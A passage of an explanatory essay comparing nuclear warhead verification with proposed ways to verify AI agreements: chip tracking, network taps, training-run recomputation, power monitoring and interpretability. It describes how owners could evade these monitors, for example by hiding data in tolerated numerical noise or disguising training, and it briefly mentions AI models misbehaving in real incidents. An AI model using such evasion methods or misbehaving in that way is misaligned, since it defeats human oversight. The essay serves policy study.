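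With the barrier in place, the two sides distrust the box instead of the warhead. The host, who owns the warhead, fears that the inspector has hidden something in the electronics that records the spectrum or transmits it by radio. The inspector fears that the host has rigged the box to show green whenever somebody presses a hidden switch. Specialists call the host's check certification and the inspector's check authentication. The two checks conflict because each side wants to be the last to have the box to itself.

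The United States, Russia and the IAEA encountered this problem in the Trilateral Initiative of 1996 to 2002, which developed a system of attributes and information barriers for surplus weapon material. Mayhew and colleagues write that the initiative lost political momentum and left questions unresolved, including the authentication of equipment.

### Britain and Norway build one together

From 2007 to 2015, Britain and Norway studied how a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them could verify a dismantlement together. Secrecy was a harder problem for them than in talks between Washington and Moscow, because the NPT forbids Britain from helping a country like Norway learn how to make a bomb.

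Britain and Norway held their main exercise in Norway in June 2009 and swapped roles. The Norwegians played hosts from an imaginary nuclear-armed country, and the British played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. The inspectors followed a mock weapon through its dismantlement, using seals and records to make sure that nobody replaced it. The mock weapon contained cobalt-60, a common industrial source of gamma rays, so no real secrets were at risk. Guarding an object made the Norwegians think about what a host can't show, and the British learned what it's like to be refused. A smaller exercise in Britain in December 2010 tested how much a sensitive site's security rules would hinder inspectors.

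Engineers from the two countries also jointly designed an information barrier, using simple and fairly cheap parts. An early version, for use in the exercise, recognised cobalt-60. They eventually aimed to build a box that could confirm weapons-grade plutonium. Joint design removes one source of suspicion, since both sides know what every component is for and can object to any they don't understand. The project also shows that two countries can agree on such a design without sharing weapon secrets.

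But a shared drawing doesn't show that a particular box matches it. The IAEA has the same problem, on a larger scale, with a reprocessing plant. The exercises did not settle how an inspector would authenticate the finished device, and Britain and Norway were friendly governments with little reason to cheat each other. A box that detects plutonium also can't distinguish a warhead from a lump of the same plutonium in a tin.

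### Choosing copies at random

An inspector could take the box apart to check it against the drawing, but that may damage it. After a measurement, the host also can't let the box leave, because traces of the spectrum might remain inside. The host can instead supply many identical copies. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes others home to dissect.

Suppose there are ten copies, and the inspector uses one and dissects one. If the host has rigged r of them, the cheating works when the copy in use is rigged and the dissected one is clean. The chance of this is

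(r/10) × ((10 − r)/9)

which is highest when r is 5, at about 28 percent. In that case the inspector also has a 50 percent chance of finding a rigged copy on the bench. If the inspector dissects two, the host's best chance falls to 17.5 percent, with three rigged copies. If the inspector dissects all nine that are left, the host can rig only one and has to hope for a one in ten chance that it's the one the inspector uses. If it isn't, the inspector will find it.

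Those are poor odds for a government that would face a public scandal if caught. But the calculation depends on two conditions. First, nobody may touch the chosen copy between the draw and the measurement, so both sides have to watch it or put it under seals that show tampering. Researchers also want such seals for AI chips. Second, the inspector must be able to recognise a rigged copy once it has been taken apart, which is difficult with a modern processor.

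### A processor from 1975

A current processor has billions of transistors, switches that make up its circuits and are far too small to see with an ordinary microscope. A few extra transistors could stay inactive until a signal triggers them to change the processor's output. In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019), Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser describe a device that addresses this problem by using a chip that predates it.

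The chip is the 6502, which came out in 1975 and ran the Apple II home computer. It has about 3,500 transistors. Its smallest features measure about 8 micrometres, which is large enough to see with a light microscope and nearly 600 times the 14 nanometres of a much more recent generation of chips. Hobbyists have photographed the 6502 and traced its whole circuit, and an inspector could compare a sample chip with their map of the circuit.

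The chip's age also makes a back door less likely, because nobody designing a cheap processor in 1975 had reason to hide one for a warhead inspection decades later. Manufacturers sold the chip in huge numbers around the world, so each side could get its own old samples from sources the other doesn't control.

A 6502 processor is extremely slow by modern standards and can directly address only 64 kilobytes of memory, but that is enough here because a coarse gamma spectrum is just a list of counts. Kütt and Glaser's prototype uses the template method. It measures a reference item, then the item under inspection, and reports whether the two spectra agree within the expected statistical error. The program is short enough for one person to read in full. Kütt and Glaser showed that the prototype could tell laboratory sources apart, but not that it works on a real warhead.

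The device still has weak points. The detector, the memory, the power supply and the circuit that turns pulses into numbers need checking as well as the processor, and some of these parts are newer. A forger could put a modern chip in an old package, so somebody has to open sample chips. The host has to worry about stray radio signals and fluctuations in the power supply, which can reveal what a computer is doing.

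No processor can verify that the reference item used to make the template was a genuine warhead. If the host offers a fake as the reference, a device that hasn't been tampered with will correctly report that all the other fakes match it. Inspectors might pick the reference themselves from missiles on active duty, on the theory that a state wouldn't leave fakes there.

Still, this is the more hopeful of the two cases for verifying code. Both sides would know the whole program and could settle it in advance, and the box has to work correctly only for the minutes of the measurement. The inspector doesn't need it afterward, and the host can destroy it. The launchers in Romania would have had to stay harmless for decades while running secret software that only the United States could examine or change.

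### Measuring less

Other researchers have tried to avoid trusted computers altogether. In 2014 Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed recording neutrons in detectors filled with droplets that turn into visible bubbles, with no electronics. The host secretly preloads each detector with enough bubbles that a real warhead should bring the count to an agreed total. If that total is 1,000 and the warhead would produce 300 bubbles at one position, the host starts that detector at 700. If the item under test matches the reference item, every detector ends near 1,000, and the inspector sees only a uniform result. The inspector decides which set of detectors to use with each item, so a host who preloads one set falsely risks being caught. The method still needs a genuine reference warhead.

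It's easier still to check that there is no warhead. In March 2023 the UN's disarmament research institute and the Swiss army staged a mock inspection at a former military site in Menzingen, Switzerland, where the host had declared there were no nuclear weapons. According to Glaser (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control and Verification*, the inspectors measured neutrons and gamma rays but recorded no spectra and stored no data. If the declaration is true, there is no warhead design to protect, so the instrument can be much simpler. But the inspectors have to make sure that nobody has shielded a weapon to hide its radiation.

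## Checking AI data centres, chips and models against a declaration

A file of AI weights gives off no radiation, unlike the warheads that inspectors looked for at Menzingen, so an inspector has to check the building, the chips, the training records and the model's answers instead. No treaty yet requires an owner to declare any of these. But researchers have proposed ways to declare and check all of them, and in 2026 several began building and testing the tools.

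### The building

The closest thing to a design information questionnaire for a data centre is the "hardware inventory report" in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026). Krawec adapted it from the lists of nuclear material that plants give the IAEA. The operator would list the chips, ordinary processors, server boards, memory, storage, networking equipment and cooling systems, and send the list in confidence to a central body. Krawec rated its feasibility as low because no central body has the power to demand it. A full counterpart to the questionnaire would also need a site plan and a network diagram.

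An inspector could check most of this on foot, by comparing the floor with the plan, counting racks, and reading the ratings on transformers and cooling units. Power and cooling capacity limit how many chips the building can run. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10 megawatts with roughly 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a unit of computing power. At that ratio, if the operator of a site with power and cooling for 100 megawatts declared only 20,000 chips, the site could run about 80,000 more. The inspector would want an explanation, much as the IAEA would for a second evaporator at Rokkasho.

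Readings of actual power use are harder to interpret. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that a power meter alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that nobody has published a false-alarm rate for detecting training this way.

The network diagram shows where data can enter and leave. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a device that would sit on every data cable between the computers and the outside world. It would hash all the traffic in both directions and send the inspector only the hashes, while the owner stored the data. Later the inspector would pick some hashes, and the owner would have to produce the matching data for a check in a protected facility. If the owner had altered that data, its hash would no longer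 match.

The two sides don't have to trust the same processor, because passive splitters in the optical fibre would give each side its own copy of the light signal. The owner could then check that only hashes reached the inspector, and the inspector could check whether the owner had tampered with them. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a smaller sum for parts. They had not yet tested the complete design. It assumes that data can leave the building only through the cables, so somebody would have to watch for hidden radio links and other routes.

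Ordinary inspections need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments could immediately send inspectors to count chips and install cameras that would show whether any were removed. Ansari agrees that such visits are possible now, but notes that they are labour-intensive and don't provide continuous monitoring.

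### The chips

The owner would declare how many chips it has and the type, serial number and location of each. A registry could track every chip from manufacture to disposal. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. Tracking new chips should be practical because only a few companies can make them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors, and just three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need.

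The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that wants to halt the most advanced AI development, has proposed strict accounting for chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At first, inspectors would have ongoing physical access to the chips in monitored facilities.

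A printed serial number is easy to copy, so researchers would prefer a secret key that the manufacturer builds into the chip. The chip can use this key to sign a report of the software or model it is running, a process called attestation. The key can also help prove the chip's location. Servers in known places send the chip a message and time its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is near the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

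The weak point is the signing key, because an owner who extracts it from the chip can use another machine to sign in the chip's name. The H100 already has such a key and can produce signed reports, but these features were designed for cloud computing, to protect customers from one another. They do not protect against an owner who can attack the chip in a laboratory. Ansari also reports that the protected mode does not yet cover jobs spread over many chips, which include all large training runs.

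One option is to seal the chip in a tamper-evident enclosure with a secure processor that monitors what the chip does. Some versions would also restrict the chip to approved models. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

Ansari argues that the enclosure doesn't have to be unbreakable. A well-equipped state could open a chip and alter its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips one by one would be extremely expensive, so each attempt only needs to leave traces an inspector can find. The IAEA relies on its seals for the same reason. A back door added at the factory would be more dangerous, because every chip in the production run would have it. Inspectors could dissect samples, as in the warhead detector scheme, but a modern AI chip, with tens of billions of transistors, is far harder to check than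 the 6502.

### The training run

During training, developers periodically save the weights in files called checkpoints so they can resume after a breakdown. For verification, the owner would also keep a log of the code, the data, the order of the data and the random numbers used, and would send the inspector a hash of each checkpoint as training went along. The hashes would not reveal the weights, but they would stop the owner from rewriting the record later.

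The inspector could then randomly pick an interval between two checkpoints and have it recomputed. A trusted computer would load the earlier checkpoint, run the logged code on the logged data, and compare the result with the later checkpoint. If there were 1,000 equal intervals and the inspector chose ten, the check would take about 1 percent as much computing as the training did.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way to check even smaller pieces. A model consists of layers, each passing its results to the next. The provider groups the layers into blocks, then records and hashes the numbers that pass between blocks. The customer recomputes a chosen block inside a protected part of a computer's memory. The method covers fine-tuning and ordinary use.

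Ansari rates these methods as still needing research, because nobody has proved the existing schemes secure or made one efficient enough for the largest training runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed overview of the field, lists a related open problem, which is that inspectors have no reliable test yet for false code and data that the owner might devise to pass a partial check.

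Even a perfect recomputation shows only that the logged work took place, not that the log is complete. To check for unlogged work, Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which the inspector adds up the chip-hours that the confirmed work needed and subtracts them from the chip-hours available. If few are left, there weren't enough for a large secret training run.

The IAEA does a similar subtraction when it balances a plant's plutonium, and both calculations depend on an accurate total. A data centre owner who exaggerated how long the declared work took would gain hours for undeclared work, so inspectors need to know how efficiently each job should run. A power meter can help inspectors estimate the total, but it can't by itself confirm that the declared work ran, as *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) acknowledges.

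### Why an honest rerun can give a different answer

Recomputation is complicated because the same calculation often doesn't give exactly the same result on AI chips. The chips round numbers after each operation, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions.

Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it works from left to right, it gets 100.4, rounds this to 100, adds the other 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101. The chip is working correctly in both cases. Real chips keep more digits, but they split very long sums among many circuits, and the order of the additions can vary with the type of chip, the software, and how many requests the chip is handling at once.

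These differences are tiny but can grow. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ. In training, the differences build up in the weights. *Hawkeye* (2026) concludes that comparing outputs is not enough to verify a computation, because the outputs may not match bit for bit even when the computation is correct. For the same reason, comparing hashes doesn't help.

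Engineers can remove much of the variation. Cankaya and colleagues report that a model's answers are already reproducible to the last bit, even with many high-performance settings, if the hardware, software and number of requests processed together stay the same. They add that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has released software that keeps a leading model's results identical, apparently with little loss of speed. The owner would have to log all the settings, and the inspector would need the same type of chip or a program that imitates it exactly.

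If exact agreement isn't possible, the inspector can use a statistical test. In *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), the verifier runs a trusted copy of the model and scores how well each token in the provider's answer agrees with it. The verifier then combines the scores of many tokens to decide whether the result looks more like harmless rounding or like a wrong model or setting. The IAEA uses the same kind of test to judge material unaccounted for.

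Tolerating small differences also lets the owner hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that after such a check about 0.1 bits per token could still carry a hidden message. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 million bits a second, which is enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, in which every chip is fully busy and the owner controls all the answers. Small measurement errors add up in the same way at Rokkasho.

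The hardware engineering firm Amodo is combining network taps with the DiFR test in a pilot system. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the system, which runs on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips.

### How many checks are enough

Inspectors can't recompute everything, so they would check a random sample. If a fraction f of the work is undeclared, one random check misses it with probability 1 − f. The chance that n checks catch at least some of it is therefore

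1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 percent of the work is undeclared (f) and the inspector makes 300 checks (n), the chance of catching the owner is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. If only 0.1 percent is undeclared, the same 300 checks have a 26 percent chance. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would raise this to 96 percent. The formula doesn't include the size of the data centre, so a large site needs no more checks than a small one to detect the same undeclared fraction.

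The same fraction is more dangerous at a larger site, though. One percent of a data centre with 100,000 H100s is 1,000 chips. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and if training uses 40 percent of that, 1,000 of them would need about a month to do 10^24 operations. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would ban any training run larger than that. An inspector who made 300 checks a month would probably catch the owner, but perhaps only as the banned run was finishing. A hundred chips, or 0.1 percent of the site, would need ten months, so inspectors would have to worry about that case too.

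The formula assumes that the inspector chooses at random, after the owner has committed to the records, and from many pieces of work of similar size. It also assumes that the sample is drawn from everything the chips did. If the inspector samples only from the owner's log, no number of checks will find work the owner left out. Network taps help because they record traffic whether or not the owner declares the work behind it.

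The checks also have to be accurate. If a check detects undeclared work only half the time, the chance of finding any in 300 checks falls from 95 to 78 percent. Checks can also raise false alarms. If declared work fails one check in 1,000, an honest owner has a 26 percent chance of at least one false alarm in 300 checks. An agreement would therefore need a way to investigate alarms without treating them as proof of cheating.

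### The model in use

When a model goes into service, the owner can declare it by giving the inspector a hash of its weights. The hash commits the owner to one exact version of the model without revealing the weights. The inspector, or a protected computer acting for the inspector, can later hash the stored file and check whether the result matches the declared hash.

Even if the right file is on the disk, another model may be answering the requests. Attestation could show that the chips are running that file, if the inspector trusted the chips. Otherwise, the inspector can recompute some of the answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the operator and the inspector use the same random numbers to choose tokens. The test could distinguish a model from a copy with less precise weights almost perfectly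 within 300 tokens, or a few paragraphs of text.

They also warn about tests that compare only the numbers inside the model. A match shows that a text is consistent with the model, but the provider could have obtained the text elsewhere and computed the matching numbers afterwards.

A cryptographic proof would spare the inspector from recomputing answers. In November 2026 the AI developer Anthropic presented FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each answer came from it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help to verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. Anthropic has released the code, but *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that proving an answer costs 70 to 95 times as much as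 producing it. A busy service could not afford to prove every answer. Proving a random one percent would add 70 to 95 percent to the cost of producing the answers, whereas recomputing the same one percent would add about one percent.

A match identifies the model that is running but does not show what it will do. An engineer who has verified a reactor's design can estimate how much plutonium it can make in a year. Nobody can work out a model's abilities from its weights in this way, so somebody has to test it. Baker and colleagues distinguish confirming that the models and outputs came about as the owner claims from confirming that the models have the required properties. The second task still depends on the first, because a safety test is useless if the owner puts a different model into service. But Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of testing models is still young, and that inspectors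 may be unable to verify many important properties even if they know they have the right model.

### Nuclear habits that carry over

Early declaration would carry over to AI with little change. Under a rule like modified Code 3.1, an owner would declare a data centre as soon as they decided to build it. Inspectors could then trace the cables while the walls were open, and engineers could install taps and meters before the chips started work. Developers could also give early notice of training runs. The agreement proposed by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would require approval and monitoring for runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, so a developer would have to describe such a run before starting it. The notice periods would need to be shorter than the IAEA's 180 days, because a developer can plan and finish a training run in less time.

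Baseline inspection has already been tried on a small scale. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) put a current sensor on the power supply of one H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of work. Kimpson gave a program only examples of the declared work to learn from, which was answering requests and standing idle. The program then flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. In continuous use it caught all 188 hidden training episodes, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

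These results depended on a good baseline. When Kimpson left idle time out of the baseline, the alarm was on for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle. The monitor was then useless, but an inspector would have noticed the problem. When the baseline contained some training, the monitor could miss hidden training and raise no alarm during declared work. Inspectors therefore have to be sure what the chip is doing while they record the baseline, just as those at Rokkasho had to compare the first laser scan with the blueprints. The trial used one chip and a very small model, and Kimpson did not test the monitor against an owner who adapts to it.

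The IAEA's precedent for protected viewing is the sealed computer in Tokyo that let inspectors read drawings without taking them away. The AI version would be a group of computers that, like an information barrier, runs an agreed check on the owner's secrets and releases only the result. Both sides would have to trust these computers, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes avoiding this problem by having each side bring computers it trusts. Both sets would recompute the same work, and the two sides would compare the results under strict controls, which include cutting the computers off from outside networks and wiping their memory.

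OpenMined, a nonprofit, has run a demonstration with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which the parties could inspect each other's code for such a check. According to Lawfare, this has an advantage over nuclear inspections because a program, unlike a human inspector, can be written to remember only what its task requires. This is an improvement for the owner, but both sides still need to know that the machine is running the code they agreed on, a problem the designers of warhead detectors also faced.

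### How far off this is

Four assessments published between 2023 and 2026 identify the same gaps but suggest different timescales for filling them.

| Assessment | What could start soon | What is missing | Cost or time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker, 2023 | A limited first inspection system | Secure, affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets | Inspections cost no more than nuclear ones, or about the same |
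| Scher and Thiergart, 2024 | Visits, chip counts, cameras | Most other mechanisms | Years of research, but under two for one enclosure |
| Baker and colleagues, 2025 | Whistleblower programmes, interviews, intelligence | Secure chips, network taps, sensors, and ways to analyse their data | No date, but "significant progress" needed |
| Ansari, 2026 | Visits, rough power monitoring, export controls | Meters inside chips, proof of training | 18 months to 4 years of research, then about 4 years to spread |

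Baker's assessment is the most encouraging, but its optimism depends on governments preparing. Baker thought they should begin with an incomplete verification system and strengthen it later, because the strongest nuclear ones all grew out of weaker systems. The United States and the Soviet Union, for instance, accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones.

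Ansari's figures suggest that if the checks have to be built into new chips, preparation would take about six to eight years, with at least half of that time spent waiting for the new chips to replace the old ones. In Ansari's pessimistic scenario, by about 2032 chip production has spread to too many places for governments to impose such designs. In the optimistic scenario, governments have until about 2036.

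Baker and colleagues propose a faster route, with six layers of evidence: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer, fully developed, should be able to verify compliance alone, so the system could still work if one failed. Engineers could fit some of the taps and sensors to chips already in use. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, likewise think that governments that made a serious effort could verify rules on data centres within a few years, using special hardware in the data centres and one jointly verified site for the confidential calculations.

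The 2026 work favours this external approach. Kimpson's sensor, Amodo's taps and FlashProve don't need a new kind of AI chip. But the sensor and taps cover one chip and one rack, while an agreement would have to cover sites with 100,000 chips or more, whose owners might be trying to cheat.

All of this concerns declared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that the proposals focus mostly on monitoring known facilities. Seven include on-site inspectors, for example. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the amount of computing needed for dangerous work shrinks. Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI, using public sources and looking only for large sites, located the data centres that house 15 percent of the world's 20.2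 million leading AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but this doesn't always reveal where the chips are.

The blogger David (in Somerville), who had surveyed the recent work, judged in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (1 December 2026) that the technical tools were not ready to deploy. If governments agreed to pause AI training today, he expects they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites to confirm the shutdown. Better tools would let them switch the data centres back on.

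## Does any visible difference separate permitted AI from prohibited AI?

Inspectors can confirm a shutdown by checking that the machines are off. If governments let data centres restart only for permitted work, inspectors would have to distinguish that work from prohibited work, much as analysts under SALT II had to tell tankers from bombers. SALT II used "functionally related observable differences" for this purpose. An AI equivalent would have to be observable, tied to function and hard to fake.

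### Why some technologies are easier to limit

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that two properties of a technology affect whether states can agree to limit it. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, and it determines how closely inspectors have to look. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors might see. Hickey (2024) applies this theory to AI in *The GPT Dilemma* and notes that the hardest technologies to monitor are widely used and have military uses that are hard to tell from civilian ones.

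Civilian uranium enrichment is hard to distinguish from military enrichment, since the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But enrichment has few uses, so a state can admit inspectors without exposing much about its army or its other industries. Warships have many uses but look different from cargo ships, and the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 operated without inspectors. Cyber weapons have many uses and are hard to distinguish from civilian software, and no treaty limits them.

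Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) places the large clusters of chips that train AI models somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology, although AI seems to belong with cyber weapons. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the building doesn't show which. A training cluster is at least a big industrial installation that needs power, cooling and scarce chips. But one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, so an inspector who checks one use may learn about the others.

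Some critics think the whole comparison between AI and nuclear arms control is mistaken. NIPP (2026), an American think tank that is sceptical of arms control, calls it a "category error" to count and cap AI like a class of weapons, because AI is a general-purpose capability. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and found this objection common. She argues that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it is useful to learn that a nuclear method won't work for AI.

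How easily two technologies can be told apart can also change over time. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as the missiles. The United States wanted inspectors to tell them apart, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s missiles stood in silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still used open pads, and American negotiators stopped asking for inspections to tell them apart. Nobody had redesigned the rockets to help arms control, but AI engineers could perhaps deliberately make permitted systems differ from prohibited ones.

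### Where an agreement draws the line

Hickey, who worked at OpenAI, took the INF Treaty as a model. According to Hickey, it was possible because both governments thought intermediate-range missiles were destabilising and were confident they could identify them. In 2024 Washington and Beijing had no comparable agreement on which AI risks they shared.

Hickey rated each stage of an AI system by how well an outsider could tell military from civilian uses. Algorithms scored very low, training data low, chips low to medium, software medium, and the hardware that a model controls, such as a missile or drone, high. Hickey therefore thought it more practical to limit weapons that use AI than to limit the models. Countries could then keep the economic benefits of general models.

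This works for a drone with a model on board because the drone has a range and a payload. It does little about cyberattacks, which need no visible weapon. Hickey also acknowledges that inspectors would struggle to confirm which model a weapon was running, since its owner could easily change the software.

An agreement could instead draw the line by scale, rather than between military and civilian uses. Baker considered rules on AI development that needs very large numbers of specialised chips, and Daley's example is a treaty under which the two countries would declare every training run above a certain size. Such a rule treats a medical model and a weapons model of the same size alike, so inspectors only need to measure scale. But it also restricts or exposes much harmless work and misses dangerous models below the threshold. An agreement that tries to ban only the dangerous models needs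 a visible sign of what a model can do.

### Differences in the machines

One possible visible difference is a chip that runs models well but trains them badly. Training takes more arithmetic for each word than running a model does, and much more memory, because the chips also have to store corrections to the weights. With common methods, running a model takes about 2 bytes of memory per weight and training it takes about 16. A model with a trillion weights would need at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each to run and at least 200 to train.

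Hickey cites researchers who expect chips designed for running models to be distinguishable from training chips. An inspector couldn't see the difference from outside the package but could pick some chips at random and time them on a standard training task. A data centre with only chips for running models could serve customers but would be poorly suited to research or to adapting models for new customers. Training and running models are also becoming more alike. Developers now do part of their training by having a model attempt many tasks and reinforcing the successful attempts. The model runs as usual while making these attempts, so chips built for running models would do much of the computation for this kind of training.

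Slow links between groups of chips are a more promising difference. Suppose two groups each train a copy of the trillion-weight model and regularly exchange their corrections, about 2 terabytes each time. Each exchange takes 40 seconds over a 400-gigabit-per-second link, but almost four and a half hours over a 1-gigabit-per-second link. A 1,000-word answer to a customer is only a few kilobytes, so the slow link hardly affects ordinary service. An agreement could allow fast links within groups just large enough to run a model and only slow links between groups, and inspectors could trace the cables to check this.

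The limit would hamper scientific computing, which often needs fast links among thousands of chips, and anyone who wanted to run a model too large for one group of chips. It would also become less effective over time. Developers have learned to exchange corrections less often and in compressed form, and a method that sends a hundred times less data can use a link a hundred times slower.

A building's size and power supply are the easiest features to see, but they show scale, not purpose. Hickey thought that heavy use of power and water could point to training, but most large models also run in large data centres after training. Ansari reports that training BLOOM, a language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day. This is an average of 150 kilowatts, far below the 10 megawatts at which satellites reliably find data centres. A cap on power would also limit every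 harmless use of the building. Daley points out that as training becomes more efficient, a site within the cap can produce a more capable model.

Meters inside the building can show more. Ansari reports that programs that analyse power use, network traffic and chip activity have recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model. These tests used cooperative data centres, and nobody has systematically tested the programs against an owner who disguises the work. Accuracy falls when a developer splits training among several providers.

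Even 95 percent accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose a site runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are secret training, and the program classifies 95 percent of each kind correctly. It flags 95 of the secret jobs and 495 of the others, so only 16 percent of the alarms are real. Kimpson's current sensor was much more accurate, but only on a single chip. Even when read correctly, the pattern shows only that a chip is training a model, not what the model is for. A long record of such patterns could also show a rival how often a company runs experiments, which is one of Daley's main worries.

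Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters that record how many operations it performs. Ansari considers them the weakest form of metering against an owner who wants to cheat, because they are meant for finding faults and software can access them.

### Differences in the models

A narrow model is limited to one kind of task, such as steering a car. Hickey thinks this limit might make AI systems easier to tell apart, because an owner can signal a narrow purpose by using a narrow system. Hickey's example is the Aegis missile defence system. In 2009 Vladimir Putin welcomed a plan to rely on Aegis because it would not work well against Russia's long-range missiles.

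The later dispute over the launchers in Romania makes the example less reassuring, because the launcher had a wider range of possible uses than the interceptor. Similarly, an inspector who confirms that a model only steers cars still doesn't know what else the computer could run.

Narrow models can also be dangerous. In 2023 an American executive order, since revoked, set a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences than for general ones, because they might help someone make a pathogen. Owners who switched to narrow models would also lose most of what makes current AI valuable. Hickey noted that developers were training ever more general models and doubted that states could get them to stop.

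The last candidate is a general model trained without hazardous material, such as detailed work on pathogens. It would be somewhat less useful to vaccine researchers and others who need that knowledge, although Hickey suggests that vetted researchers could have access to a fuller model.

Checking such a claim means proving that hazardous material is absent from an enormous collection of text. If one document in a million is hazardous, an inspector reading at random would need to read about three million documents for a 95 percent chance of finding one. A program could search them all, but it might miss some hazardous documents, and the owner might leave others off the list. Hickey points out that fine-tuning data reveals more about a developer's intentions because it is smaller and more specific. Even an accurate list doesn't show what the model can do. The model may derive hazardous knowledge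 from harmless sources or get it from documents that a user supplies, and an owner may be able to restore what the developer left out.

| Difference | Can outsiders see it? | Does it limit function? | Would it hold up against a cheat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that train badly | Only by testing samples | Partly | Probably, if inspectors choose the samples |
| Slow links | Only by tracing cables | Yes, for large training runs | Only while somebody watches the cables |
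| Size and power | Yes, by satellite at large sites | Only the scale of work | Yes, at large sites |
| Workload patterns | Only with meters | No, they record use | Nobody has systematically tested this |
| Narrow models | Only by testing the model | Yes | Not on test results alone |
| Filtered training data | Only with the owner's records | Partly | Only if the records are complete |

A data center's size and power use come closest to the visible differences SALT II required, because satellites can measure them and the owner can't easily fake them. But they reveal almost nothing about what a model is for. The features that show a model's purpose are in the software.

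### Reading function from the weights

Inspectors under the INF Treaty had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe the missiles as identical on the outside but different in their warheads. Inspectors told them apart with a neutron detector, and any trained expert could repeat the measurement and get the same answer. Fujimoto and Benz find no comparable measurement for AI.

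Interpretability, the study of how a model's weights produce its behaviour, is the closest thing to a way of seeing the difference. For years, researchers hoped to break a model down into parts they could understand, like the components in a circuit diagram. An inspector with such a diagram could look for the part used to plan cyberattacks.

That is still a long way off. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems (Smith, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. It used to aim mainly at a full understanding of a model's mechanisms but now favours research likely to help with safety within 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). A full understanding had proved difficult, and Anthropic needed help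 sooner to investigate why its models had misbehaved in real incidents.

The team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text. A model processes its input in many layers, and a tool called the J-lens shows which concepts the model represents partway through, before it answers. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report, as an early result, a version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools of this kind, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

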